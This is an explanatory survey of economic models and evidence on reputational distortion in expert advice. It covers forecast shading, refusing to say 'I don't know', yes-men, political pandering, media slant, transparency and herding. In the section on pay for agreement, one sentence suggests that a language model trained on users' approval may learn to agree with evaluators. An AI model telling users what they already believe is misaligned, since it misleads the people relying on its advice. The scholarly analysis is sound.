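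Suppose everyone expects a company's sales to grow by 2 percent, but an analyst's own data suggest 6 percent. Her data are about as reliable as the general expectation, so her best estimate is 4 percent. An evaluator who assumes she is reporting her raw data will judge her by how close her report is to actual growth, so she does better to report 4 percent than 6 percent.

The evaluator could instead expect her to report her best estimate, and would then infer from a report of 4 that her data pointed to 6. She would rather appear to have had data pointing to 4, which would have led to a best estimate of 3, so she reports 3. The same problem arises with any way of reporting that lets the evaluator work out her data, because she will want to appear to have had different data.

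Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that full honesty fails in this way for all but exceptional priors and preferences, provided signals vary smoothly and are informative about ability. It survives, for example, if a signal is either exactly right or worthless, because any report other than the true signal is then certain to be wrong. Honesty is also possible if nobody has a prior expectation towards which the expert could shade her report. A client could in principle restore honesty with payments that depend on the message, but Ottaviani and Sørensen exclude these from the model to study reputation alone.

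The expert can instead say less. The analyst can credibly report whether her data point above or below 2 percent, because if they point to 6 percent, she expects "above" to be better for her reputation. She then gives the same advice whether her data point to 2.1 percent or 9 percent.

*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whose signal lies between −1 and 1. The sign gives the direction of the evidence and the size gives its strength. In equilibrium, at most two different messages can carry information, so the expert can convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength.

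Often she cannot convey even that. With two possible states and E at 0.5, she can give informative advice only if the prior is between about 0.493 and 0.507. If her signals could take only two values, the range would be 0.25 to 0.75. The range is narrower here because many experts have weak signals, and even a slight prior in favour of the high state makes "high" the safer report for them. Some still say "low" in equilibrium only because that message covers more signals, which makes it less risky. At a prior of 0.505, experts say "low" for every signal below 0.33, including some that favour the high state. The evaluator therefore treats "low" as weak evidence, and an expert who says it loses less when she is wrong. This adjustment can offset only a tiny imbalance in the prior.

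The limit of two messages and the narrow range depend on assumptions about the experts' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen built a three-message example by making extreme signals more common among uninformed experts. In the sales example, where signals can be arbitrarily strong, an analyst can always credibly say "above" or "below", even if everyone is already fairly sure of the outcome. The general result is only that experts cannot credibly report everything they know.

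This loss of information is hard to detect in a forecaster's record. A rational client interprets each message correctly, so forecasts based on the messages are right on average, and public information cannot improve them. To prove that a forecaster withheld information, a researcher would need to see the forecaster's private information and show that it predicted the outcome better than her forecast did.

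### Experts who know their own ability

An experienced expert may know how reliable her signals are. If the evaluator expects experts to report their signals honestly, an able expert is less tempted to hide a surprising signal because she trusts it more. But the evaluator can then treat a surprising report as a sign of ability, which gives less able experts a reason to make surprising reports too.

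In the two-signal example with the prior at 0.8, an expert who didn't know her ability could communicate nothing. If experts know their ability, able ones report every low signal honestly, and uninformed ones report about 38 percent of theirs honestly. The resulting reputations are as follows.

| Report | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| "High" | 0.53 | 0.11 |

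An unexpected report earns an expert a better reputation than an expected one if both prove right, and also if both prove wrong. An uninformed expert still often gives the expected report, "high", because it is much more likely to be right. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, an informative equilibrium always exists when experts know their own ability, no matter how strong the prior is.

Experts can also be tempted to exaggerate. If the sales analyst knows her ability and the evaluator expects to hear her best estimate, she wants to report more than 4 percent. Able analysts give more weight to their own data, so their estimates lie further from the common expectation, and an extreme estimate suggests ability. In equilibrium, though, evaluators don't believe extreme claims just because experts make them. Each message again covers a range of beliefs, and Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples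 suggest that the ablest experts' views most often sound more moderate than they are, because less able experts send the same messages.

### Refusing to say "I don't know"

An expert who doesn't know the answer to a question may not admit it. Suppose, for example, that only 40 percent of the questions clients ask have an answer that anyone could know in advance. Half of all experts are able, meaning that they know the answer to these questions and recognise the ones nobody can answer yet. The others can do neither. Every question eventually turns out "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so a guess is right half the time.

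If all experts were honest and the evaluator checked only whether their predictions came true, every uninformed expert would say "I don't know", and so would able experts facing an unanswerable question. An expert who said this would have a 0.375 chance of being able. Only able experts would make predictions, so a correct prediction would raise an expert's reputation to 1. A blind guess would therefore yield an average reputation of at least 0.5, compared with 0.375 for admitting ignorance. Uninformed experts would start guessing, and so would able experts facing unanswerable questions.

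Political scientists who modelled this problem proposed that the evaluator also check whether the question was answerable. An able expert then has no reason to guess at an unanswerable question, because the evaluator will take the guess as a sign that she couldn't tell it was unanswerable. An uninformed expert who admits ignorance keeps a reputation of 0.5 if the question is unanswerable and loses it otherwise, so her expected reputation is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A guess helps her only if the question is answerable and she guesses right, which gives an expected reputation of 0.4 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.2, so she admits that she doesn't know.

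If more than half of all questions were answerable, she would go back to guessing. The check also works only if someone can judge afterwards what a good expert could have known. That may be easier for a medical diagnosis than for the effect of a new tax.

*Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) considers the opposite situation, in which competent experts can always identify the right action but incompetent ones cannot. A competent expert might know, for example, which patients a drug will help. If looking incompetent would harm her enough, she pretends not to know and makes the same recommendation for every patient.

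### Advice that hides the outcome

In these models, the evaluator sees the state regardless of what the expert says. But if an analyst advises against funding a start-up and investors follow her advice, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) studies experts whose advice can affect how much evaluators learn.

Suppose a start-up has a 0.4 chance of being good, an analyst's signal is right with probability 0.7, and investors will fund the company only if they think its chance of being good is at least 0.5. After a favourable signal, the analyst puts that chance at 0.61. If she recommends the company, investors fund it and learn whether it is good, and her expected reputation is 0.46. If she advises against it, they never find out and judge her by how plausible her advice sounded. Investors who trusted her would then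 believe with probability 0.78 that the company was bad, which gives her a reputation of 0.54. She therefore advises against the company to protect her reputation, even though she expects it to succeed.

If investors always saw the outcome, the expert could be honest for any prior between 0.3 and 0.7. When her advice determines whether they see it, she can be honest only for priors between 0.5 and 0.7. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because the companies that lose credible recommendations are the unknown ones that need them most.

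A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose investors fund any company whose chance of success they put at 0.25 or more. If an analyst whose signals are right with probability 0.65 advises against the start-up, their estimate falls only to 0.26. They still fund it and see whether it succeeds, so she loses nothing by being honest. An analyst who is right with probability 0.70 can lower the estimate to 0.22, in which case investors don't fund the company and never see whether it would have succeeded. Investors can therefore learn from the less accurate analyst but not from the more accurate one. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. A second analyst can weaken it if her favourable advice might get the company funded, but under other conditions competition makes honesty harder.

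*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. It assumes that a good reputation makes failures more visible, because clients carry out a respected adviser's recommendations on a larger scale. A respected adviser therefore needs a higher probability of success before she recommends a risk. This holds only if failure damages a good reputation enough compared with what success adds, and the paper includes a counterexample in which the relationship can reverse.

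### Choosing between two speakers

The experts discussed so far are rewarded according to what the evaluator believes about them. An evaluator who must choose between two speakers can also influence them through whom she picks when both seem equally credible. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that this choice can make honest advice possible.

In their basic model, the state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker knows it exactly and the other, the "quack", knows nothing about it. The evaluator has a rough estimate of the state. If her estimate is accurate to within 0.5, she can reject any claim more than 0.5 away from it. A quack who claims 0 passes this test half the time, while one who claims 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the evaluator tossed a coin whenever both speakers' claims passed, the quack would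 make moderate claims.

The evaluator can remove this advantage by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims. In the best equilibrium for her, the quack spreads his claims evenly over the whole range, and the expert tells the truth. However, she gains nothing from this rule when she applies it, because the two speakers then seem equally likely to be the expert. Hörner and Onuchic prove that an equilibrium with honest experts exists, but real evaluators might settle on a different one. They mainly apply the model to people who compare answers from two chatbots.

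### A laboratory test

Researchers can rarely see what a real expert privately knew. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) supplied that information themselves in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan. The reporter could see a ball's coloured shell, which was her signal, but not its coloured core, which was the state. In one urn every shell matched its core, and in the other the two colours were unrelated. The ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knew which.

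This is the two-signal model with E at 0.5, so honesty is an equilibrium up to a prior of 0.75. The researchers set the proportion of blue cores at 0.6 in some rounds and 0.8 in others. Reporters had to report blue shells truthfully but could call an orange shell blue. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned that probability in euros, and a scoring rule rewarded the evaluator for accuracy. 94 people played 64 rounds with changing partners. The results below come from the second half, after participants had experienced both priors.

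Reporters chose the honest plan 49 percent of the time when the prior was 0.6 and 37 percent of the time when it was 0.8. The difference is statistically significant and is in the direction the theory predicts. But about half the plans were dishonest even at 0.6, where honesty was an equilibrium.

That alone doesn't refute the model, because misreporting is also an equilibrium at a prior of 0.6, and in a third equilibrium reporters are honest 57 percent of the time. Given how evaluators actually behaved, reporters also had a weaker incentive to be honest at 0.6, where honesty raised the expected assessment by 2.4 percentage points, than to misreport at 0.8, where misreporting raised it by 10.4. Behaviour varied widely between people. About 41 percent of reporters misreported most of the time under both priors, and 15 percent changed their behaviour as the theory predicts. Another 30 percent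 were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying.

The theory predicted evaluators' behavior less well. They should have drawn weaker conclusions from a mistaken blue report at a prior of 0.8 than at 0.6, because more reporters who saw an orange shell reported blue, which made the report less informative about the signal. An evaluator who knew how often reporters misreported would have put the chance of an informative urn after such a mistake at 44 percent at a prior of 0.8 and 40 percent at 0.6. Evaluators' actual averages were 30 percent at 0.8 and 35 percent at 0.6. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. This mistake is easy to make at a prior of 0.8, because someone who always says "blue" is right 80 percent of the time.

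Further sessions replaced the evaluators with computer programs. When 47 new participants faced a program that treated every report as honest, honesty rose to about 66 percent at a prior of 0.6 but hardly changed at 0.8. Another 48 faced a program that started with no firm assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, and they behaved much as reporters had with human evaluators. Reporters could evidently find the honest strategy when it was clearly better for them, which was only when the evaluator already trusted them.

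Meloso and colleagues advise firms to trust experts more on very uncertain questions and to discount their advice when the firm already has accurate information. An expert who contradicts a strong expectation may deserve more attention than one who confirms it, since experts in this experiment were only under pressure to confirm it.

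## Telling the evaluator what the evaluator already believes

An expert who expects her evaluator to learn the truth may still slant her advice towards the more likely outcome, but she has some reason to be right. Often the evaluator learns the truth only after deciding the expert's future, or never learns it. The evaluator then has little except her own opinion to judge the advice by.

Suppose a town must choose between two flood defences, A and B, and the public thinks A is the right choice with probability 0.7. Half of all advisers are competent and always know which option is right. The others are right 60 percent of the time, and no adviser knows which kind she is. If they all report honestly, competent advisers recommend A 70 percent of the time and incompetent ones do so 54 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Bayes' rule then gives

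reputation after recommending A = 0.70/(0.70 + 0.54) = 0.56

reputation after recommending B = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.46) = 0.39

Both start at 0.50 and change before anyone has seen a flood. The public's inference is reasonable, because competent advisers are right more often and the public thinks A is probably right, so a recommendation of A is evidence of competence.

An adviser whose evidence points to B puts the chance that B is right at 0.63. If nobody will find out which choice was right, she still does better to recommend A. Every adviser with evidence for B does the same, so all advisers recommend A and the public learns nothing from them. The town makes the right choice 70 percent of the time. Honest advice would raise this to 80 percent.

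Now suppose the public learns the truth with probability q before it judges her. Advice that proves right earns a reputation of 0.625, and advice that proves wrong earns zero. If she recommends A against her evidence, she can expect 0.23 when the truth comes out and 0.56 when it doesn't. Recommending B brings her 0.39 on average in both cases. She is honest if

0.39 ≥ 0.23q + 0.56(1 − q)

which requires q to be at least 0.51. The truth has to come out about half the time, and in time to affect her career.

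### Pay for agreement

Firms can create the same temptation through pay. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered a manager who asks a worker to investigate a question and has only her own finding to compare with his. Paying him more when the two findings are close encourages him to investigate, because careful work usually brings him closer to her finding than a wild guess would. But it also encourages him to guess what she found.

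Suppose the question is how far demand for a product will differ from last year's. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The worker's and the manager's findings each equal the difference plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The worker's pay falls as the squared gap between his report and the manager's finding grows. If he knows nothing about her finding, his best guess of it is half his own. He reports that half, and she doubles it to learn exactly what he found.

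Then he overhears something in a meeting, which amounts to her finding plus another error with a variance of 1. His best report becomes

report = 0.2 × his finding + 0.6 × what he overheard

The manager can subtract the part of the report that repeats her own finding, but she can't remove the error in what he overheard. His report reduces the variance of her belief about demand only from 0.50 to 0.48, whereas his finding alone would have reduced it to 0.33. He also has less reason to investigate, because doing so now reduces the expected squared gap by only 0.07, compared with 0.5 before.

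Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, points out that this is not a career-concerns model. A contract sets the worker's pay, and nobody is trying to infer his ability. The model resembles the flood example because both use the evaluator's opinion in place of the truth, so agreement is rewarded even when the evaluator is wrong. The same may be true for a language model trained on users' approval.

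Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform favours centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the demand example, the manager could ask the worker for his finding and for what he overheard, then use both to work out the best guess of her own finding. He would then gain nothing by misstating either. But he would have to admit what he had heard about her opinion, and both of them would have to know how large the errors were, which seems impractical in an annual appraisal.

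Distorted advice is not always too moderate. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, study an adviser whose client pays her to research how much to invest. She wants to overstate her findings if the project is expensive and understate them if it is cheap. The client does best by committing to ignore extreme recommendations when the project is expensive and mild ones when it is cheap.

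### Decisions that investors want to see

Shareholders also have opinions about what a company should do. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, showed that managers who care about the current share price may follow those opinions even when their own, better information contradicts them.

Suppose a company will be worth 100 if its manager picks the right one of two strategies and nothing otherwise. Investors think strategy A is right with probability 0.7, and everyone knows that the manager's evidence is right with probability 0.8. If investors believe she follows her evidence, they value the company at 90 when she picks A and 63 when she picks B. A manager with evidence for B can raise the price by 27 by picking A, although the company's expected value given her evidence is then only 37.

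Once every manager picks A, investors learn nothing from the choice and the price falls to 70. That is still more than the 63 they would pay if they thought a manager had found evidence for B, so a manager with that evidence still picks A. The average company is worth 70, but it would have been worth 80 if managers had acted on their evidence.

The price in this example reflects the chance that this particular decision is right. The manager's ability is not in doubt, so she isn't protecting a reputation for skill. Brandenburger and Polak found that investors' prejudices may prevail however many informed firms face a similar decision, and that this wastes more information than herding among profit-maximising firms. With the numbers above, the first profit-maximising firm to move would follow its own evidence, and the others could learn something from it.

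Advisers may favour what looks good to the client even when they care about neither reputation nor share prices. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows how good several projects are and wants what her client wants, except that she gives no weight to the value he would get from rejecting them all. She steers him towards projects that look better from the outside, sometimes even when both of them would prefer another. An adviser's agreement with her client therefore doesn't prove that she is worried about seeming able.

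### Pandering before an election

Elected leaders face a sharper form of the problem because they need only be more attractive than the challenger. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). In the model, voters want a competent leader but may not learn the result of a policy before they vote. Stanford's business school, where Shotts teaches, described the central idea as an unequal burden of proof (Stanford GSB, 2011). A popular policy needs less evidence in its favour than an unpopular one, so it is the safer choice when voters are unlikely to find out which was right.

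In the flood example, an incumbent who doesn't know his own competence has evidence for the unpopular option, B. Voters assume he follows his evidence, and they keep him if his reputation is higher than the challenger's.

| Challenger's reputation | What the incumbent needs to win | What he does with evidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | To avoid being proved wrong | Chooses B |
| 0.5 | To choose A and not be proved wrong, or to choose B and be proved right | Chooses B only if voters learn the truth with probability 0.79 or more |
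| 0.6 | To be proved right | Chooses B, if voters are equally likely to learn the result of either option |

Pandering is a danger mainly in the middle row. An incumbent who is far ahead can make an unpopular choice and still win, and one who is far behind gains nothing from a popular choice unless it visibly works. A Stanford GSB account of the model uses Shotts's term "true leadership" for choosing the better policy when the public opposes it.

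Canes-Wrone and colleagues also found that a leader may adopt an unpopular policy that he believes is wrong. The last row shows how this could happen. Suppose the incumbent knows that he is incompetent and has evidence for A, so that A is right with probability 0.78. If voters will learn the result of A with probability 0.2 and that of B with probability 0.9, he has a 16 percent chance of being proved right if he chooses A and a 20 percent chance if he chooses B. If voters still assume his choice is honest, he has a reason to choose B.

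Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined when US presidents followed public opinion. According to Newswise, a research news service, they found that presidents whose approval was well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the table. Simple flattery predicts it less readily, since we would expect a president who badly needs support to flatter the most. But the finding is a correlation, and presidents may also become unpopular by taking unpopular positions, which would explain the lower end of the pattern without any model of reputation.

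Voters may worry more about a politician's aims than about his competence. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, assume that every official knows which policy is best for the public, but only some officials want it. In each of two periods there is one decision to make, and an election may come between them. Suppose the popular option is right with probability 0.7 and an official shares the public's aims with probability 0.6. If voters get no feedback before the election and officials value a second term more than getting their way in the first, every official takes the popular option. Voters can then expect the following number of right decisions out of two:

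- 1.4 if they decide both by referendum;
- 1.2 if they leave both to an official they cannot remove, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge;
- 1.3 if they elect a politician, who copies the referendum in the first period and acts like a judge in the second.

The politician's figure always lies between the other two, so electing him is never the best arrangement under these conditions. That changes when voters may learn the truth about the first decision. Suppose officials value a second term twice as much as getting their way in the first. Full pandering can then occur only if the chance that voters learn the truth is below 25 percent. Above 50 percent, there is an equilibrium in which even officials with other aims make the right first decision, because they expect voters to find out, and the expected total rises to 1.6. Between 25 and 50 percent, an official with other aims sometimes takes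 a popular option that happens to be right, which helps the public.

Maskin and Tirole therefore argue for giving technical decisions to officials who do not face election, especially when results come slowly. They cite research by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne on employment discrimination in the United States. Workers filed more charges in states where judges had to win re-election than in states where judges were appointed, and fewest where appointed judges served for life. Besley and Payne attributed the difference to incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. Those incentives could still come from judges' fear that voters who disagree with them will remove them, whatever those voters think of their ability.

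Politicians can also pander by spending. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official spends on an interest group to show that she shares its concerns. If voters are unsure how much she likes to spend in general, her behavior depends on whether they can see how the spending affects the deficit. She runs a larger deficit than an unelected official would when they can't see this, but may show restraint when they can.

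### News that fits its readers' expectations

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied the reasoning of the flood example to news. Readers who are unsure how accurate a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe. Suppose one town thinks A is true with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. After an honest report of A, the same newspaper would have a reputation of 0.56 in the first town and 0.39 in the second. A newspaper that wants to seem reliable in both towns therefore has a reason to print different stories in each, even if its readers don't enjoy agreement for its own sake.

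The theory predicts less slant when readers can soon check the facts, so weather forecasts should be less slanted than reports on the effects of a distant war. Gentzkow and Shapiro also expected competition between independent outlets to reduce slant, since one outlet's report can expose the slant in another's.

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, they measured actual slant by how often newspapers used phrases typical of one party's politicians, such as "personal accounts" for a proposed change to Social Security (Marginal Revolution, *Is "media bias" just good business?*, 2006). They then compared each newspaper's slant with campaign contributions from the zip codes it served, and found that slant matched readers' politics. In the version published in 2010, which covered 433 newspapers, readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted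 for far less.

This is good evidence that newspapers respond to demand, but it doesn't show why readers demand like-minded news. They may take agreement as a sign of accuracy, as in the reputational model, or they may just enjoy it. To separate the two, a researcher would need to have readers learn the truth sooner without changing their political tastes. A newspaper that slants to seem accurate should then slant less, while one that slants to please its readers should change little.

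### What the evaluator should observe

If advisers distort their choices because someone is judging them, the evaluator might gain by seeing less. Prat finds that seeing the consequence of an adviser's action helps her, but seeing the action itself can hurt her, even when she also sees the consequence.

His leading example has two equally likely states, say a good takeover and a bad one. Half of all advisers are able, which means they always recognise a good takeover but can only guess when it is bad. The other half guess every time. An adviser who gets a "buy" signal is therefore more likely to be able (0.60) than one who gets a "don't buy" signal (0.33).

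Suppose the client sees both the recommendation and whether it was right, and expects the adviser to be honest. If she wrongly says "don't buy", her reputation falls to zero, because an able adviser would have recognised a good takeover. If she wrongly says "buy", she keeps a reputation of 0.5. After a "don't buy" signal, her expected reputation is 0.33 if she reports it and 0.56 if she says "buy". She therefore won't report honestly, and the client does no better than he would by tossing a coin.

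Now suppose the client sees only whether the decision was right. The adviser's reputation is then 0.6 if it was right and 1/3 if it was wrong. (Prat gives 2/5 for a wrong decision, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and his argument works with either.) The adviser can do no better than follow her signal, so the decision is right with probability 5/8, and the client also learns something about her.

If able advisers could also recognise a bad takeover at least three quarters of the time, they would report honestly even with their actions in view, and the client would learn more by watching than by leaving the actions secret. Prat shows that the evaluator should promise not to look at the action only when one signal is such good news about ability that advisers with the other signal would conceal it. That promise is hard to keep, because once an adviser has acted on her signal, the evaluator would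 learn more from seeing the action than from the result alone, and would learn most in the cases where the promise is needed.

Fear of visible failure stops an adviser from conforming, so the evaluator can more safely watch actions when she is also likely to see their results. Prat takes this as an argument for delaying disclosure rather than refusing it. Sweden, which has an old and strong freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out.

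Prat also suggests a link with a study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1992), who found that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension clients discuss strategy with their fund managers, whereas mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The result is consistent with Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund have different clients, and lower returns do not show that anyone suppressed a useful signal.

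The case for transparency rests largely on problems that Prat's model leaves out. His adviser cares only about her reputation and cannot shirk, take a bribe or favour a friend. Holmstrom showed in 1979 that when contracts can reward what the employer observes, more information about a hidden action never harms the employer. In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters need to see officials' actions to identify and remove those who don't share their aims. If a city kept all its planning advice secret to protect its advisers' candour, it would also protect corrupt advisers.

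Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat tested both sides of the argument in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). In 1993 most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, discovered that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings. It then agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse what members said before and after the change, and compared newer members, who had more reputation still to make, with longer-serving ones. The newer members showed signs of preparing more thoroughly and conforming more. A measure of whose remarks influenced later discussion suggested that the gain from preparation was the larger effect.

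This design separates reputation from deference better than the newspaper study does. New members may well have been in awe of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, but he chaired the committee both before and after 1993, so awe of him doesn't easily explain why they changed. They may still have feared a hostile reading by politicians or the press, but that is more a fear of blame than a concern about seeming competent.

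## Copying the consensus and exaggerating against it

Members of the Federal Reserve's committee hear some of their colleagues before they speak. Similarly, managers and forecasters can often see what rivals have built or predicted before they commit themselves. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager may then copy an earlier investment even when he has substantial evidence against it. Economists call this reputational herding when he does it to protect his reputation for ability.

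### Sharing the blame

In a simple version of the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of all managers are able and have evidence that is right with probability 0.8, while the others have evidence that is right with probability 0.5. No manager knows whether he is able, and each cares only about how able he will seem once the result is known.

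The important assumption is that able managers observe parts of the same truth, while the others observe unrelated noise, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*. In the extreme case, two able managers always have the same evidence, so they are either both right or both wrong.

The first manager has favourable evidence and invests. The second manager has unfavourable evidence and a starting reputation of 0.50. If evaluators expect him to act on his own evidence, his reputation changes as follows.

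| Second manager's choice | Reputation if the project succeeds | Reputation if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Declines | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The second manager is left with a reputation of 0.46 if he follows the first into a failure, but only 0.13 if he makes a mistake alone. Able managers never disagree in this model, so if two managers disagree, at least one of them is not able, and the result suggests which one.

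The second manager's evidence and the first manager's cancel out, so the second still gives the project an even chance of success. He can expect a reputation of 0.56 if he invests and 0.33 if he declines, so he invests. Evaluators who understand this learn nothing from his choice, and his reputation stays at 0.50. That is still better than the 0.33 he could expect if he declined and they concluded that he had unfavourable evidence.

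Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required this link between able managers' evidence. If all the evidence is independent, the second manager's reputation is 0.62 when he is right and 0.29 when he is wrong, whatever the first manager did. He expects a reputation of 0.45 from either choice, so he has no reason to copy.

### Herding without shared evidence

In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out that the second manager is indifferent here only because the project started with an exactly even chance of success. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager can't learn anything about his own ability from his evidence alone. In the symmetric example, this assumption holds only if the prior probability of success is one half. Ottaviani and Sørensen found no good reason for the assumption and showed that without it, herding generally occurs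 even when managers have no shared evidence.

Let the prior be 0.6 instead, and let all the evidence be independent. A manager picked at random still has correct evidence with probability 0.65. By the rule for a single expert in an earlier section, he can act honestly as long as the public belief lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The first manager's prior of 0.6 is inside that range, so she acts on her signal. If she invests, the public belief rises to

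(0.6 × 0.65)/(0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35) = 0.74

This is above 0.65, so the second manager ignores his own signal. An unfavourable signal would bring his estimate back down to 0.6, and he could then expect a reputation of 0.48 from investing and 0.42 from declining.

If the first manager declines, the belief falls only to 0.45 and the second manager acts on his own evidence. If the second manager also declines, the belief falls to 0.30 and the third manager declines regardless of her own evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that a herd is certain to start if the line of managers is long enough, whatever the prior.

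An even prior doesn't always prevent herding either. Ottaviani and Sørensen added a third possibility, that a manager's investigation turns up nothing useful. In the example with independent evidence and an even prior, if this happens a fifth of the time, the second manager still copies a first manager who invests.

Copying can be harmless or lose the owners money, depending on the project's payoffs. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 2, a project with a 0.6 chance of success loses 0.2 on average. The second company's owners would reject it if they could see both managers' evidence, but their manager invests. If a failure loses only 1, the owners would want to invest too.

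In that second case, the manager does what an investor with her own money would do. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe how such investors start an information cascade, in which each rationally ignores her own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. If each investor's evidence is right with probability 0.55, those who join the cascade are wrong with probability 0.434, barely less than the 0.45 they would face by following their own evidence alone. The improvement is small because everyone after the first few investors adds nothing to what the others know. An observer who saw only a series of identical investments could not tell whether the investors cared about profit or reputation.

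Shared evidence does matter in some settings. If two managers are considering unrelated projects, the second learns nothing about his own project from the first one's choice, so he has a reason to copy it only if able managers tend to get the same kind of signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubted that this would often be true of unrelated decisions. Shared evidence can also sustain a herd that would otherwise eventually break because some managers receive conclusive evidence.

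Whether able managers see the same evidence also matters when managers have some idea of their own ability. In the example with an even prior and a general reputation of 0.50, suppose a manager has private reason to think he is able with probability 0.6. He will contradict the first manager if the evidence is independent, where the limit is 0.55, but copy her if able managers see the same thing, where the limit is 0.67. When good private news puts managers' belief in their own ability above the limit, they act on their evidence, and some managers with worse news contradict the first manager in order to resemble them. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier used this idea in *Herding over the Career* (1999), where managers copy when they are young and know little about their own talent, and set themselves apart later.

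### The value of being the only able expert

The second manager has another reason to differ if able people compete. Matthias Effinger and Mattias Polborn, in *Herding and Anti-Herding* (2001), consider experts who are worth most when no other expert is able. A bank that already has one excellent forecaster might pay much less for a second.

In the first example, where able managers share their evidence, let the second manager earn 1 if he alone is able, v if both managers are, and nothing otherwise. Agreement now has a drawback. It makes him look able, but it makes the first manager look able as well. If the first manager invests on favourable evidence, the second manager's behaviour depends on v:

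- if v is above 0.40, he copies her whatever his evidence;
- if v is between 0.09 and 0.40, he acts on his own evidence;
- if v is below 0.09, he does the opposite of what she did, even if his evidence agrees with hers.

In the last case, his contrary choice reveals as little as copying would. A client who sees two advisers disagree shouldn't assume they thought independently.

### A forecaster's reputation and a forecaster's prize

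A forecaster chooses a number, so she can shift her forecast towards or away from the consensus by a little or a lot. Ottaviani and Sørensen compared two reasons for doing so in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006).

The first is reputation. The sales analyst in the earlier section had data suggesting growth of 6 percent when everyone else expected 2 percent. Her best estimate was 4 percent, but she reported 3 percent to clients who expected to hear her best estimate. If k is the weight that an honest forecaster would give her data, which is one half here, shading applies it twice:

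forecast = general expectation + k² × (her data − general expectation)

Once clients expect this shading, her forecasts become less precise, but they are no longer too close to the general expectation on average.

The second reason is that forecasters compete for awards. Many newspapers and trade bodies name a forecaster of the year, and the winner gains customers while the runner-up gains almost nothing. A forecaster therefore has to consider both how likely an outcome is and how many rivals would share the credit for predicting it.

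To find her best forecast, measure everything from the general expectation and let the outcome and the error in each forecaster's data both have a variance of 1. A forecaster with data d has a best estimate of d/2. Her rivals each publish C times their own data. If the outcome is x, their forecasts centre on Cx, and as long as C is below 1 they fall short of x by more when x is large. Few rivals are therefore close to an unusual outcome. When there are many forecasters, she chooses the forecast f that maximises

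(probability that the outcome is close to f) / (number of rivals who are close to f if it is)

With normal distributions, this is the same as maximising

−(f − d/2)² + (1 − C)² × f²/(2C²)

The first term penalises her for leaving her best estimate, and the second rewards her for leaving the crowd. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2f − d = (1 − C)² × f/C²

In equilibrium she uses the same rule as everyone else, so f = Cd. Substituting this and simplifying leaves

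C² + C − 1 = 0

The positive solution is C = 0.62, above the honest weight of 0.50. The sales analyst therefore publishes a forecast of 4.5 percent instead of 4. This is anti-herding, because her forecast is further from the consensus than her information warrants.

Forecasters exaggerate more when their data are less accurate. If the errors in their data have a variance of 4, the honest weight is 0.20 and the contest weight is 0.39, almost twice as large. If the variance is 0.25, the weights are 0.80 and 0.83.

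The two motives also differ in how much a reader can learn from the forecast, and a biased forecast may be more useful than an unbiased one. In the contest, a reader who knows the weight can undo the exaggeration by dividing by it, which recovers the forecaster's data exactly. Under the reputation motive, forecasts are unbiased in equilibrium, but they lose information that the reader cannot recover.

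### Different forecasts from identical beliefs

David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum showed in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) that forecasters may disagree in public even if they have identical information. In their model, a forecaster's employer pays for accuracy and for the publicity that comes with a winning forecast.

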